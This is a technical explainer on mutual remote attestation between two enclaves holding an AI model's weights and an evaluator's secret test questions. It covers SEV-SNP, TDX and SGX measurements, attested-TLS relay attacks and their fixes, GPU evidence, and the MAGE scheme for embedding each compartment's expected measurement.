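# Mutual attestation and jointly agreed launch policies for two-party enclave workloads

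## Two parties, two enclaves and what a measurement proves

In mutual attestation, two isolated programs each check what software the other is running before they exchange anything secret. It is part of confidential computing, the branch of computer security that protects data while a processor is working on it, rather than on a disk or network. A launch policy sets the conditions that must hold before the programs' joint computation may start or receive keys and data. Two organisations with conflicting interests have to agree on that policy in advance, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what it contains, where it is stored and who can change it.

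The running example is an AI evaluation. A model owner wants to keep the weights of its language model (the numbers that training produced) secret. An evaluator has test questions that lose their value once the model owner has seen them. The model owner puts its weights and serving code into compartment M, and the evaluator puts its questions and scoring code into compartment E. E sends questions to M, M returns answers, and only a score leaves the two compartments. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind with a proprietary Google model and a private benchmark.

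### What each side fears

The evaluator mainly fears that its questions will end up in training data. If it tests the model through the ordinary API, the model owner receives every question in plain text, and a contract or a promise not to keep logs does little to prevent an accidental leak. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong signs of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator also has to worry that the model answering its questions is not the one it agreed to test.

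The model owner risks losing the weights, which took a very large investment to develop and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading developer's weights unencrypted just to keep a benchmark private. E is also a risk, because a scoring program that nobody on the model owner's side has read could collect answers for some other purpose.

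The two parties could settle much of this by reading each other's code, but some of that code is also secret. Serving code contains trade secrets, and scoring code can reveal the evaluator's method.

The machine's operator, usually a cloud company and sometimes one of the two parties, can ordinarily read the memory of any virtual machine it hosts. It can also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and return false results. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk on the chipmaker AMD's technology, adds malicious devices and a doctored starting image to these threats. His threat model relies on the operator only for availability. The hardware can't stop an operator from switching the machine off, so an enclave can protect secrets from the operator but cannot guarantee that the evaluation will finish.

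### How a chip measures an enclave and signs the result

An enclave is a region of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the operator. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single process. AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (2021) protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is usually called a confidential virtual machine. The chip creates a fresh memory key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an operator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

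Encryption alone is not enough, because the operator still loads the program. To address this, the chip computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the operator loaded. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same value.

On SEV-SNP the hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines, issues a start command and then hands over the initial memory one page at a time. AMD's firmware on the chip keeps a running value, the launch digest $LD$, and updates it with every page. Powell gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

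$$LD \leftarrow \mathrm{Hash}(LD \,\|\, \text{page} \,\|\, \text{metadata})$$

where $\|$ means joining end to end. A finish command then fixes the value. Each step takes in the result of the one before, so one altered byte, one missing page or a different order of loading produces a different measurement.

SGX works on the same principle with smaller pieces, and *Mage* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes the process in detail. The ECREATE instruction starts the hash with the enclave's size. For each page of 4,096 bytes, EADD adds the page's position and access permissions, and EEXTEND adds the contents 256 bytes at a time, which takes sixteen calls. EINIT finalizes the hash, and the enclave's code can run only after that.

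Whole virtual machines raise a complication. What the operator loads at launch is normally just the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system, so a plain launch measurement covers very little of M. Wilke and Scopelliti, in *SNPGuard*, assemble open-source tools that extend it:

- The hypervisor hashes the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small temporary file system for early start-up) and the kernel's command line, and writes those hashes into the firmware image before loading it. The launch measurement now depends on them.
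- As the machine starts, the firmware recomputes the three hashes and halts if any of them differs. A hypervisor that wrote false hashes would either stop the boot or change the measurement.
- The command line can carry one further hash, the root of a tree of hashes over every block of the main file system. The kernel checks each block against the tree as it reads it.

Besides the register that records its launch, each TDX virtual machine has four runtime registers that software can add to but never overwrite. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives the update as $\mathrm{RTMR} \leftarrow \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{RTMR} \,\|\, \text{value})$, which is the same chaining as before with the hash function specified.

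The chip signs the measurement so that the operator cannot make one up. The signed report, or evidence, contains the measurement, the security versions of the chip's firmware, and 64 bytes that the enclave chooses. On SEV-SNP, the chip derives its signing key from a secret unique to that chip and the firmware's security versions, so a machine stuck on old firmware cannot produce the signature that belongs to a newer version. AMD publishes a certificate for the matching public key. On TDX, a small Intel enclave on the same host signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The evidence proves nothing if the chip's secrets leak or the chipmaker mishandles its certification keys, so both parties rely on the chipmaker.

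### Releasing a key to M

One-way attestation is enough to get the weights into M without revealing them to the operator. Wilke and Scopelliti implement a procedure that closely fits this case. The model owner puts the weights and serving code on an encrypted disk, then gives the operator the disk and a starting image that contains no secrets.

1. The operator launches M, and the chip measures the starting image. M boots as far as it can and waits, since it has no key for the disk.
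2. The model owner sends M a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. M generates a temporary key pair, places the nonce and the public key in the 64-byte field, and asks the chip for a signed report.
4. The model owner checks the signature up to AMD's root certificate, the nonce, the firmware versions, and the measurement, which must equal the reference value it computed beforehand.
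5. If everything matches, the model owner encrypts the disk key so that only the holder of M's temporary private key can recover it, and sends it. M unlocks the disk and starts serving.

The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The public key inside the report is just as important, because without it the operator could forward a genuine report from M, attach its own key, and obtain the disk key. Step 5 is key release, and almost every design for joint computation includes some version of it.

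This procedure is enough for the model owner, who filled the encrypted disk, but it gives the evaluator little information. The measurement covers the starting image and is the same whatever the disk contains. An evaluator about to send questions to M would also want evidence about the serving code. To provide it, M's start-up software has to hash the decrypted files before running them and add the result to the evidence, for instance through a TDX runtime register.

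### Who plays which role

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines attestation by roles, and one organisation or machine may hold several at once. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence against a policy and reports a result, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to hand over a key. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier compares with the evidence. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to produce trustworthy evidence.

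In the walk-through, M is the attester, AMD is the endorser, and the model owner fills every other role. In a nearly identical use case in *RFC 9334*, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to a device that has passed attestation. A policy may require an exact match with a reference value, or it may accept any value in a given set or range. A range can be used to set a minimum security version.

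Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that this standard model usually runs one way, with the relying party never having to prove anything. When M and E attest to each other, each is both attester and verifier. The role of reference value provider then becomes awkward, because when the evaluator wants to check M, the organisation best placed to supply M's reference value is the model owner, the party the check is meant to guard against.

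### Three ways to arrange M and E

The most direct layout gives each party its own confidential virtual machine. M and E have separate measurements and evidence, they can run in different data centres on chips from different makers, and a hardware boundary keeps the weights out of E's memory. However, each side must judge a complete software stack, and on a public cloud part of that stack may belong to the operator. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the major providers' offerings and found that all of them keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some also intervene in attestation. This would put the operator back into M and E's trusted computing base, although both had meant to exclude it.

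M and E can also be two enclaves on one machine. SGX provides a simpler method for this case, called local attestation. M requests a report addressed to E's measurement, and the processor authenticates the report with a secret key that only an enclave with exactly that measurement can obtain. E can then check the report immediately, without certificates. Chen and Zhang have this situation in mind when they describe enclaves from different developers who trust each other's inspected code more than each other's reputation. The drawback is that both enclaves depend on a single processor and a single operator. SGX also required developers to rewrite their software, which Wilke and Scopelliti say hindered its adoption, and a large model's serving code would need a lot of rewriting.

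A third option is to run both parties' code inside one confidential virtual machine, as two sandboxed components. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype on SEV-SNP that separates the components using WebAssembly, a portable code format that runs in a restricted environment. The chip measures the kernel, the sandbox and a supervising program called the attestation agent only as a whole. It has no separate measurement for M or E, whose code arrives after launch.

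Software therefore has to attest to the individual parts. The agent creates a key pair and has the chip include a hash of the public key in the signed report. It then signs the manifest, a file that lists the participants, their components and the permitted flows of data. A participant checks the chip's signature on the report and the agent's signature on the manifest before uploading anything. The agent rejects a component whose requested permissions differ from those in the manifest.

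Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, describe a similar design for cloud workloads that share one TDX virtual machine. Whenever a workload requests evidence, their agent puts a hash of that workload's identity in the 64-byte field. They decided against the runtime registers because those only accumulate, so a verifier would need the full history of workloads the machine had admitted.

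Sharing a machine avoids duplicating the operating system, and the sandbox's slowdown is tolerable for many uses. Thijsman and colleagues measured overheads from negligible to about a factor of two, depending on how a program uses memory. But only software now separates M from E, and a bug in the agent or the sandbox could expose the weights to E or the questions to M while the chip continued to sign valid reports. Their design therefore requires that the agent be open source or that every party audit it. The sandbox controls which channels exist but does not inspect what passes through them. If the manifest lets E send the model owner a free-text result, E could put the test questions in it.

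### What a measurement leaves open

A matching measurement identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) calls the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave that leaves remote login enabled produces a valid signed hash, and an administrator can then log in and change the code. The problem is worse when the code is secret because, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026), a verifier who cannot see the program learns only that something with this digest is running, and cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. If published code has a reproducible build, anyone can recompute the measurement from source, though *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that auditing and compiling source code to get a trustworthy reference value is beyond most users.

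*Attestable Audit* proposes running an automated audit of the secret source inside an enclave and publishing only the signed findings. Its prototype uses Bandit, which scans Python code for common security mistakes. A clean scan would somewhat reassure an evaluator, but a model owner who wanted to copy the questions could probably write code that passes such a scan.

The measurement also doesn't identify an owner, because anyone who launches the same image with the same settings gets the same value, including an operator with its own copy of M. Identifying the owner requires separate fields. SEV-SNP lets the owner supply a signed block containing the expected measurement. The firmware aborts the launch if the signature is invalid or the measurement doesn't match, and it puts a hash of the owner's public key in the report. SGX similarly reports a hash of the developer's key. Chen and Zhang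 warn against accepting that key in place of a measurement, because it admits every enclave the developer has ever signed, including old and vulnerable ones.

The last gap is that M's launch measurement stays the same even if an attacker exploits a bug in M an hour after launch. A fresh nonce does not help much, because it proves that the chip signed the report recently, while the measurement inside may describe a launch from weeks ago. Runtime registers narrow the gap, provided that the software adding to them has not been compromised. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues observe, the attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

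Designers mostly agree about this machinery and its limits, but disagree about the policy built on it. They disagree about whether to keep the accepted measurements inside M and E themselves, in a joint policy that both parties fix before launch, or with a coordinator, an enclave that belongs to neither workload. They also disagree about who should write and sign the list, since each party knows its own code best and has the most to gain from misdescribing it, and about whether two parties need a neutral person, company or piece of software at all. Another open question is what happens to the agreement when software or firmware has to be patched partway through, and the measurements or security versions no longer match those both sides accepted.

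## How two compartments verify each other before data moves

When the model owner released a disk key to M, only M had to produce evidence. Before E sends M a test question, each compartment must produce evidence and check the other's, and the two must set up an encrypted connection that nobody else can read. We assume for now that each already knows which measurement to expect from the other.

### The exchange, message by message

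In the simplest version, M and E agree on a fresh key using Diffie–Hellman. Each side combines its own private value with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same secret. Attestation also proves where the private values are.

1. M sends E a nonce, $n_M$, and E sends M its own, $n_E$. Each will insist on finding its own nonce in the other's evidence, which rules out a report from an earlier run, such as one that predates a firmware update or one whose temporary key has since leaked.
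2. M generates a private value $x$ and a public value $X = g^x$ inside its enclave, and E generates $y$ and $Y = g^y$. Anyone who held $x$ or $y$ could compute the session key, so these values must never leave encrypted memory.
3. Each compartment asks its chip for evidence with a hash in the 64-byte field: $d_M = H(\text{"M"} \,\|\, X \,\|\, n_E)$ for M and $d_E = H(\text{"E"} \,\|\, Y \,\|\, n_M)$ for E. As in key release, the hash stops an attacker from attaching its own public value to a genuine report. The letter at the front keeps a compartment from accepting its own report if somebody sends it back, a risk when both parties run the same software.
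4. They swap public values and evidence. E then makes the same checks that the model owner made before releasing the disk key. The signature rules out a report that ordinary software made up, the firmware versions rule out a genuine chip with a known hole, and the measurement rules out a genuine enclave running another program. E also recomputes $d_M$. M does the same with E's evidence.
5. If every check passes, M computes $Y^x$ and E computes $X^y$. Both equal $g^{xy}$, and each side feeds that secret and a hash of all the messages so far into a key derivation function to get the session key $K$. A compartment that derived the key before checking could send data to an unverified peer through a simple programming mistake.
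6. Each sends a short authentication code that it computes with $K$. Matching codes show that both sides saw the same messages and that both accepted. If a code is missing or wrong, the exchange stops, and no question has left E.

All this takes very little time compared with an evaluation that runs for hours. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) reports Markus Rudy's measurements of Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems. Setting up a connection and delivering one side's evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP and 1,020 on TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds.

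### What goes wrong when the evidence leaves out the channel

Most developers would rather use TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, than write their own exchange. A TLS server proves its identity with a signing key, which it may keep for months. It also creates a new key share for each connection, which is used to produce the keys that encrypt the data. Many attested TLS designs put a hash of the signing key in the evidence and leave the key share out.

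That omission lets an attacker impersonate M if it obtains M's signing key and can redirect E's traffic. The attacker answers E's connection with its own key share, signs the handshake with M's key, and passes along genuine evidence from M. The chip's signature, the versions, the measurement and the hash of the signing key are all correct, but E is connected to the attacker. Evidence with just a nonce is weaker still, because it shows only that some genuine enclave answered recently. The six-step exchange prevents this impersonation because the evidence contains $X$, the same value that produces $K$.

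Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call the outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. The attacker reads each request, forwards it to the real service over a second connection, and returns the real answer. An evaluator would get a correct score and have no reason to suspect that someone had copied its questions. They identify two sets of resources that are each enough for the attack:

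$$T \wedge R \Rightarrow \text{relay}, \qquad T \wedge B \Rightarrow \text{relay}$$

$T$ is the ability to pass the client's identity check, $R$ is access to a live enclave that the client's policy accepts, and $B$ is a copy of the secret that the evidence attests to. When one key both identifies the server and anchors the evidence, $T$ supplies $B$, so an attacker needs to steal only that key.

According to the public vulnerability record *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, tied attestation evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the channel. On both SEV-SNP and TDX, an attacker who extracted that key could relay the session.

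An enclave's key may be weak from the start, however hard it is to extract. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS keys, and that the chip signs whatever hash it receives without checking how the software made the key. Cloning a virtual machine can repeat its random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could also return poorly random values while signalling success.

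### The repair

The repair is to put into the evidence a value that only the two ends of this particular connection can compute. TLS 1.3 already has a function for this, the exporter, which derives such a value from the connection's own secrets. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, use it after an ordinary TLS handshake. E sends M a request containing a fresh context value, and both compute

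$$v = \text{TLS-Exporter}(\text{"Attestation"}, \text{context}, 32)$$

which gives 32 bytes. M places $H(pk \,\|\, v)$ in its evidence, where $pk$ is the public key in its certificate. E computes the same hash from its own end of the connection and rejects the evidence if the two differ. The roles then reverse, and E attests to M over the same connection.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to E and another to M. The two connections have different secrets and therefore different values of $v$, so evidence that M produced for one is useless on the other. Stealing M's signing key no longer helps, because the attacker would also have to make M's chip sign the value from E's connection.

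For this to work, M must generate its signing key inside the enclave and never export it. The evidence includes a separate hash of the public key so that E can check which key the evidence refers to. The TLS software must also run inside the enclave and be part of the measurement. If the operator can request evidence another way, it can choose the contents of the 64-byte field and defeat the protection. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues also forbid both TLS session resumption and sending data before the handshake finishes, since either could let data through before the check.

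Cloud services often use a proxy at the gateway, which ends the client's TLS connection and opens a new one to the server. Ritz (2026), in *SEAT Proxies*, observes that this breaks the binding, because M's evidence then refers to a connection that E is not on. M and E need either a direct connection or a second encrypted channel, inside the first, that the gateway cannot decrypt.

Attesting after the handshake leaves a short period in which the connection is encrypted but not yet attested. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection too soon. TLSLatch, a system built by Gu and colleagues, prevents this by holding back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It attests the server's temporary key share directly, works with unmodified applications, and supports attestation in both directions. In their tests, small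 requests finished 57 to 66 percent faster than with a design that nests one encrypted tunnel inside another.

The same connection can also carry later checks. E could send its questions in batches and demand new evidence, with a new context value, before each batch. These checks would reveal changes in the serving code only if the evidence includes runtime measurements. Even then, a change between two checks can go unnoticed, as Mihalcea (2026) warns in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*.

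### Formal analyses and the IETF's work

Researchers sort attested TLS designs by whether the chip signs the evidence before, during or after the handshake. Signing beforehand is simplest, but slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, show how an attacker can replay old evidence inside a certificate.

Signing during the handshake fixes the timing and has attracted most of the formal analysis. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tried four values as the link between evidence and connection: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and a value that TLS can export early in the handshake. They also tried three combinations of these values. None of the seven options tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt application data, and all allowed relays. They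 doubt that signing during the handshake can achieve this without a later step.

By September 2026, researchers had counted fourteen published vulnerability records and advisories against such designs, with severity scores from 6.3 to at least 9 out of 10. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, moved to attestation after the handshake that month. The researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable.

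The advisories show that vendors take the relay flaw seriously, but the formal results have limits for M and E. The relay analysis assumes that the attacker has the server's temporary signing key and that only the server attests. Mutual attestation would probably make the relay harder to hide, because an attacker with only M's key could not pass M's check on E and so could not fetch genuine answers. The attacker could still read any questions E sent first, which is the loss the evaluator fears most. Sardar is also an author of the competing design, which attests after the handshake, and in July 2026 he and his co-authors described its formal analysis as unfinished.

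The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardize attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, includes mutual attestation and requires formal analysis alongside the specification. The charter also forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation. This makes it harder to design secure attestation within the handshake, which Sardar argues would require such changes.

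*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) competes with the exporter design above. It carries evidence in TLS extensions during the handshake and lets the peers attest to each other. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that its binding value contains no shared secret and so cannot stop relays. They accept that a later attestation step in the same proposal might stop relays, but think it would make the early step unnecessary.

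The IETF's SEAT working group is still some way from finishing a standard. At its March 2026 meeting, 7 participants had read the latest version of the early-attestation draft and 19 had not, according to the minutes (IETF, *SEAT Working Group meeting*). In late October, the IETF listed the document on goals and use cases as the only one the group had adopted. Both protocol proposals were still individual drafts, revised in September. Anyone building M and E now has to choose a binding design without a finished standard.

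### Whose compartment is it?

A securely bound channel shows only that the other end is a compartment running the right software, not which one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and an earlier IETF proposal, both of which send evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client therefore doesn't check the server's identity, and an attacker can divert the connection to any enclave, anywhere, that runs the same software. One compromised machine could therefore undermine every connection that relies on that software's measurement.

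An attacker could divert the evaluator's connection to a copy of M that has the correct serving code but a different model on its disk, or to a copy on a machine that the attacker has physically tampered with. The model owner's concern is that a stranger could launch E's published scoring code, load it with their own prompts, and get M to answer them. SEV-SNP can report an owner's signature on the launch image, but the signature does not show who launched it, because anyone who copies the image can copy the signature too.

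*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to, arguing that diversion does harm only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. Relays also become harder if a trustworthy organisation controls the premises. Such proof deals with tampering, but a machine on well-guarded premises could still run somebody else's copy of M.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTEE*, tie the participants' identities to the attestation itself. They rely on a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who owns a public key. With M and E as the participants, the protocol would run as follows:

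- M generates a long-term key pair inside its enclave and puts a hash of its name and public key in its evidence. The authority checks the evidence and issues a certificate that joins M's name, public key and measurement. E registers in the same way.
- For each session, the authority signs a list of the intended participants and a fresh session number, $sid$.
- M and E exchange signed temporary values and derive a shared key, $GK$.
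- Each produces new evidence containing $H(ID \,\|\, \text{participant list} \,\|\, sid \,\|\, GK)$, where $ID$ is its own name. The other checks the measurement and recomputes the hash.

The last step is a form of channel binding, since only someone who holds $GK$ can produce or check the hash. The hash also covers the names, so a copy of M that a stranger launched would fail because it lacks M's long-term key.

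Zhang and colleagues designed the protocol for larger groups, where each participant produces session evidence once instead of once per partner. Two parties save no work this way, because each has only one partner. With two parties, their key formula also reduces to $2 r_M r_E G$, where $r_M$ and $r_E$ are the two private values and $G$ is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. This is ordinary Diffie–Hellman with a constant factor. Only the binding of names to evidence remains useful to M and E.

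The security proof assumes that the authority checks evidence correctly and colludes with nobody. This means trusting an outside organisation, which the two parties may not want to do. The proof also assumes that participants follow the protocol inside their enclaves, which is reasonable only if M and E have each checked that the other's measured code follows it.

*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) describes a lighter arrangement, in which a broker gives a workload an ordinary certificate or key only after the workload's evidence has passed. A copy of M run by a stranger would never receive the model owner's credential. But if the model owner runs the broker, the certificate shows the evaluator only that the model owner was satisfied, so E should still ask M for evidence directly. M should also use separate keys for its name and its evidence,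 since Gu and colleagues found that if both share one key, an attacker who steals it can defeat both checks.

### Who shows evidence first

One compartment has to send its evidence first, and the other may then disconnect without sending its own. Evidence reveals details about the sender's system, though it contains no weights or questions. An attacker can use the firmware versions to identify which published attacks might work. A changed measurement shows that the model owner has updated M, and anyone who can guess what M runs can compute the hash and confirm the guess. On SEV-SNP each chip has its own signing key, so a recipient can also tell when two sessions used the same processor. Mihalcea warns that details like these could be used to track a device across connections.

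In a TLS connection, M would normally be the server and E the client. If M attests during the handshake, any stranger who connects may be able to collect M's evidence before proving anything. If M attests after the handshake, it can request E's certificate first and send evidence only to a client it recognizes, as Sardar, Fossati and colleagues recommend. It also makes sense for E to send its evidence first, since M is the one that strangers can reach.

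Once both sides have shown certificates, the order in which they send evidence matters much less. The real evaluator already knows which measurements and firmware versions it agreed to accept, so it will learn little from M's evidence. An outside verifier could check the evidence and give the other side only the verdict. This would hide the details from that side, but the verifier would see them and could also learn who was connecting to whom and when.

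### When M and E share a machine

If M and E are SGX enclaves on one processor, they can use local attestation to verify each other, following the steps in the tutorial *Local Attestation*. E sends M its measurement over any channel, trusted or not. M uses the EREPORT instruction to create a report addressed to that measurement, with M's Diffie–Hellman public value inside. E obtains the report key from the processor with EGETKEY and uses it to check the report. E then reads M's measurement from the report and creates a report for M in the same way. After M has checked it, the two derive a shared key.

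The public values serve the same purpose here as in the remote exchange. Without them, each enclave could verify that the other existed on the machine, but the operating system, which carries their messages, could still read or replace them.

A successful check shows that both enclaves run on the same processor, since only that processor can produce the report key. It doesn't show anyone outside that the processor is genuine, because two programs in a software imitation of SGX could also pass each other's checks. The model owner therefore has to attest M remotely before giving it the weights, and the evaluator has to do the same with E before giving it the questions. Local attestation can replace remote attestation only between M and E.

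### Evidence from the GPU

A large model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's evidence does not cover. The weights and the test questions both pass through GPU memory, so both parties need to know that the GPU is genuine, what firmware it runs, and whether its protected mode is on. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered this mode since the Hopper generation. The GPU has its own signing key, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia. It uses this key to sign a report that describes its firmware and includes a nonce. The driver inside M sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, so the operator cannot read the data that passes between them.

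Birkholz and colleagues call a machine of this kind a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts. Sardar's comparison of attested TLS designs does not cover composite devices, but they face a problem closely resembling the relay problem. An operator could pair genuine evidence from M with a genuine report from a GPU in another rack, while M sent the weights to an unprotected card.

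M can prevent this by treating the GPU report much as it treats its public value. Its measured driver requests the report from the GPU that will receive the weights, using a nonce derived from $n_E$, and confirms that the report belongs to the encrypted session it has just opened. M then includes the report's hash in its own evidence:

$$d_M = H(\text{"M"} \,\|\, X \,\|\, n_E \,\|\, H(\text{GPU report}))$$

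E checks both signatures and both sets of versions, and now depends on two chipmakers. If M uses several GPUs, each one must provide a report.

M's start-up code could instead check the GPU itself and load the weights only if the GPU passes. E would then need to examine only M's evidence. But the list of acceptable GPU firmware would be part of M's code, and the evaluator would have to read that code to see which firmware the model owner accepts.

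## First position: build the accepted measurements into the compartments

M and E can check each other's evidence only if each already holds the measurement it expects from the other. The most self-contained approach is for the two developers to build these measurements into the compartments before launch, so M and E can check each other without contacting any other party.

### The case for leaving everyone else out

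If M instead fetches E's expected measurement from a server when it starts, whoever controls the server can send the measurement of some other program. M will then accept that program, because its evidence is genuine and its measurement matches. As Imamura points out, an outside supplier of reference values can authorise any code. The server, its operating system and its administrators therefore become part of the trusted computing base. This is Chen and Zhang's main reason to avoid a third party, since they want the application's security to depend only on the processor and the enclaves' own code.

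OPERA, an attestation service for SGX, illustrates what can happen when one side cannot check the other. Its server enclave checks each client enclave before giving it a signing key, but the client cannot check the server, so software on the user's side has to detect a bad key later. An attacker could give the client a key the attacker chose, watch for the error message, and learn that the user is running on the same machine.

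Building the values in also protects them from the operator. The chip measures them together with the code, so editing them changes the compartment's measurement.

### The circle

One-way hard-coding is easy. If M contains nothing about E, the evaluator can wait for M's final measurement and copy it into E. The trouble starts when M must contain E's measurement as well. Write $C_M$ and $C_E$ for the two compartments' code and data without the expected values, and $m_M$ and $m_E$ for their final measurements. The developers would need

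$$m_M = H(C_M \,\|\, m_E), \qquad m_E = H(C_E \,\|\, m_M)$$

and each of these values depends on the other.

For example, a toy hash starts at 0 and, for each number $b$ in a program, replaces the running value $s$ with the last two digits of $7s + b$. If M's code is the numbers 12 and 45, the running value is 12 and then 29, so M's measurement is 29. If E's code is 30 and 9, the running value is 30 and then 19, so E's measurement is 19. Adding 19 to the end of M changes M's measurement to 22. Adding 22 to the end of E changes E's measurement to 55, so the 19 inside M is now wrong. Replacing it with 55 changes M's measurement to 58, so the 22 inside E is now wrong.

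This never settles. Ignoring hundreds, M's measurement is always 3 more than the number at its end, and E's is always 33 more. No pair of numbers satisfies both rules. With a real hash, a consistent pair might exist by chance, but nobody knows a better way to find it than guessing, which would take something like $2^{256}$ attempts for a 256-bit hash.

### Accepting the developer's signature instead

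Since SGX evidence also includes a hash of the developer's key, M could contain the hash of the evaluator's key, and E the hash of the model owner's. The keys stay the same when the code changes, so this avoids the circular dependency. Either party can also ship a bug fix without telling the other. According to Chen and Zhang, existing methods for two enclaves on one machine mostly work this way.

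The owners of M and E cannot give each other that freedom. The model owner could sign a version of M that writes every test question to disk, and E would accept it. The signature proves only that M came from the model owner, which the evaluator never doubted. Developer signatures suit two teams in one company much better than two organisations with opposed interests.

Newer SGX processors let a developer add product numbers and configuration values, so that a peer can accept some of the developer's enclaves and reject others. Chen and Zhang doubt this helps much, because it relies on the developer to manage those values properly. Signatures from auditors would be harder for either party to abuse, but they bring back a third party. A peer that checks for an exact measurement accepts only one build, no matter who signed it.

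### How MAGE breaks the circle

Chen and Zhang presented their solution, MAGE, at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Since a processor builds up a measurement page by page, anyone who knows the running value partway through, and everything that comes after, can finish the calculation without seeing what came before. In simplified notation,

$$H(X \,\|\, Y) = H(H(X) \,\|\, Y)$$

Both developers add the same segment, $A$, to the end of their compartments:

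$$A = H(C_M) \,\|\, H(C_E)$$

The final measurements are then $m_M = H(C_M \,\|\, A)$ and $m_E = H(C_E \,\|\, A)$. To find E's measurement, M reads $H(C_E)$ from its own copy of $A$ and continues the hash through the rest of that copy:

$$H(H(C_E) \,\|\, A) = H(C_E \,\|\, A) = m_E$$

E finds $m_M$ in the same way. This removes the circular dependency because $A$ depends only on the code that precedes it, and neither compartment stores a final measurement.

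With the toy hash, the running values before the segment are 29 for M and 19 for E, so each compartment ends with both numbers.

| Compartment | Code | Value before the segment | Shared segment | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 12, 45 | 29 | 29, 19 | 43 |
| E | 30, 9 | 19 | 29, 19 | 53 |

M takes 19 from its segment and continues through 29 and 19, which gives 62 and then 53, E's measurement. E takes 29 and gets 32 and then 43, M's measurement.

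Now suppose the evaluator changes the last number in E's code from 9 to 10 but doesn't change the segment. E launches with the measurement 2, and M rejects it because the expected measurement is 53. Editing E's segment to match the new code doesn't help, because M uses its own copy. With a real hash, a match therefore shows that E runs the code the parties listed and holds the same list as M.

### The same calculation with SHA-256

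The simplified equation is not literally true of SHA-256, the hash function that SGX uses. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, updating a running state of eight 32-bit words. It then mixes in a closing block that contains the total length and outputs the hash. A finished hash of $C_E$ would already include a closing block, so continuing from it would give the wrong answer. In MAGE, $H(C_E)$ stands for the running state before that block.

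M therefore needs the amount of data that went into the state to write the correct total at the end. It also needs the segment's position in E's memory, which SGX also measures. Each entry in the segment takes 48 bytes: 32 for the state, 8 for the count and 8 for the position. The entry leaves out access permissions because the prototype always makes the segment read-only.

To derive $m_E$, M's code does the following:

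1. It loads E's stored state and count into an ordinary SHA-256 routine.
2. It feeds in the block that SGX would produce on adding the segment's page to E.
3. It feeds in the page's contents from its own copy, in sixteen pieces. Each piece takes one block for its position and four for its data.
4. It adds the closing block and reads off the result.

For a one-page segment this comes to 81 blocks and the closing one.

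The operator has to load the segment last. Intel's standard loader puts other pages after the data, so the prototype needs a modified loader on every machine that runs M or E. It also needs a modified signing tool to fill in the segment. Chen and Zhang also describe a version for the standard loader, in which the segment includes a hash of the pages that come after it in each compartment. When M needs E's measurement, it fetches those later pages from ordinary storage, checks them against the hash and includes them in the calculation.

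### What it costs to run

The prototype adds 62 KB of memory to each enclave. The segment takes one 4 KB page, and about 58 KB is code. The code could be smaller if the enclave already contains a SHA-256 routine. That page has space for 85 entries, but M and E need only two, which fill 104 bytes with a short header.

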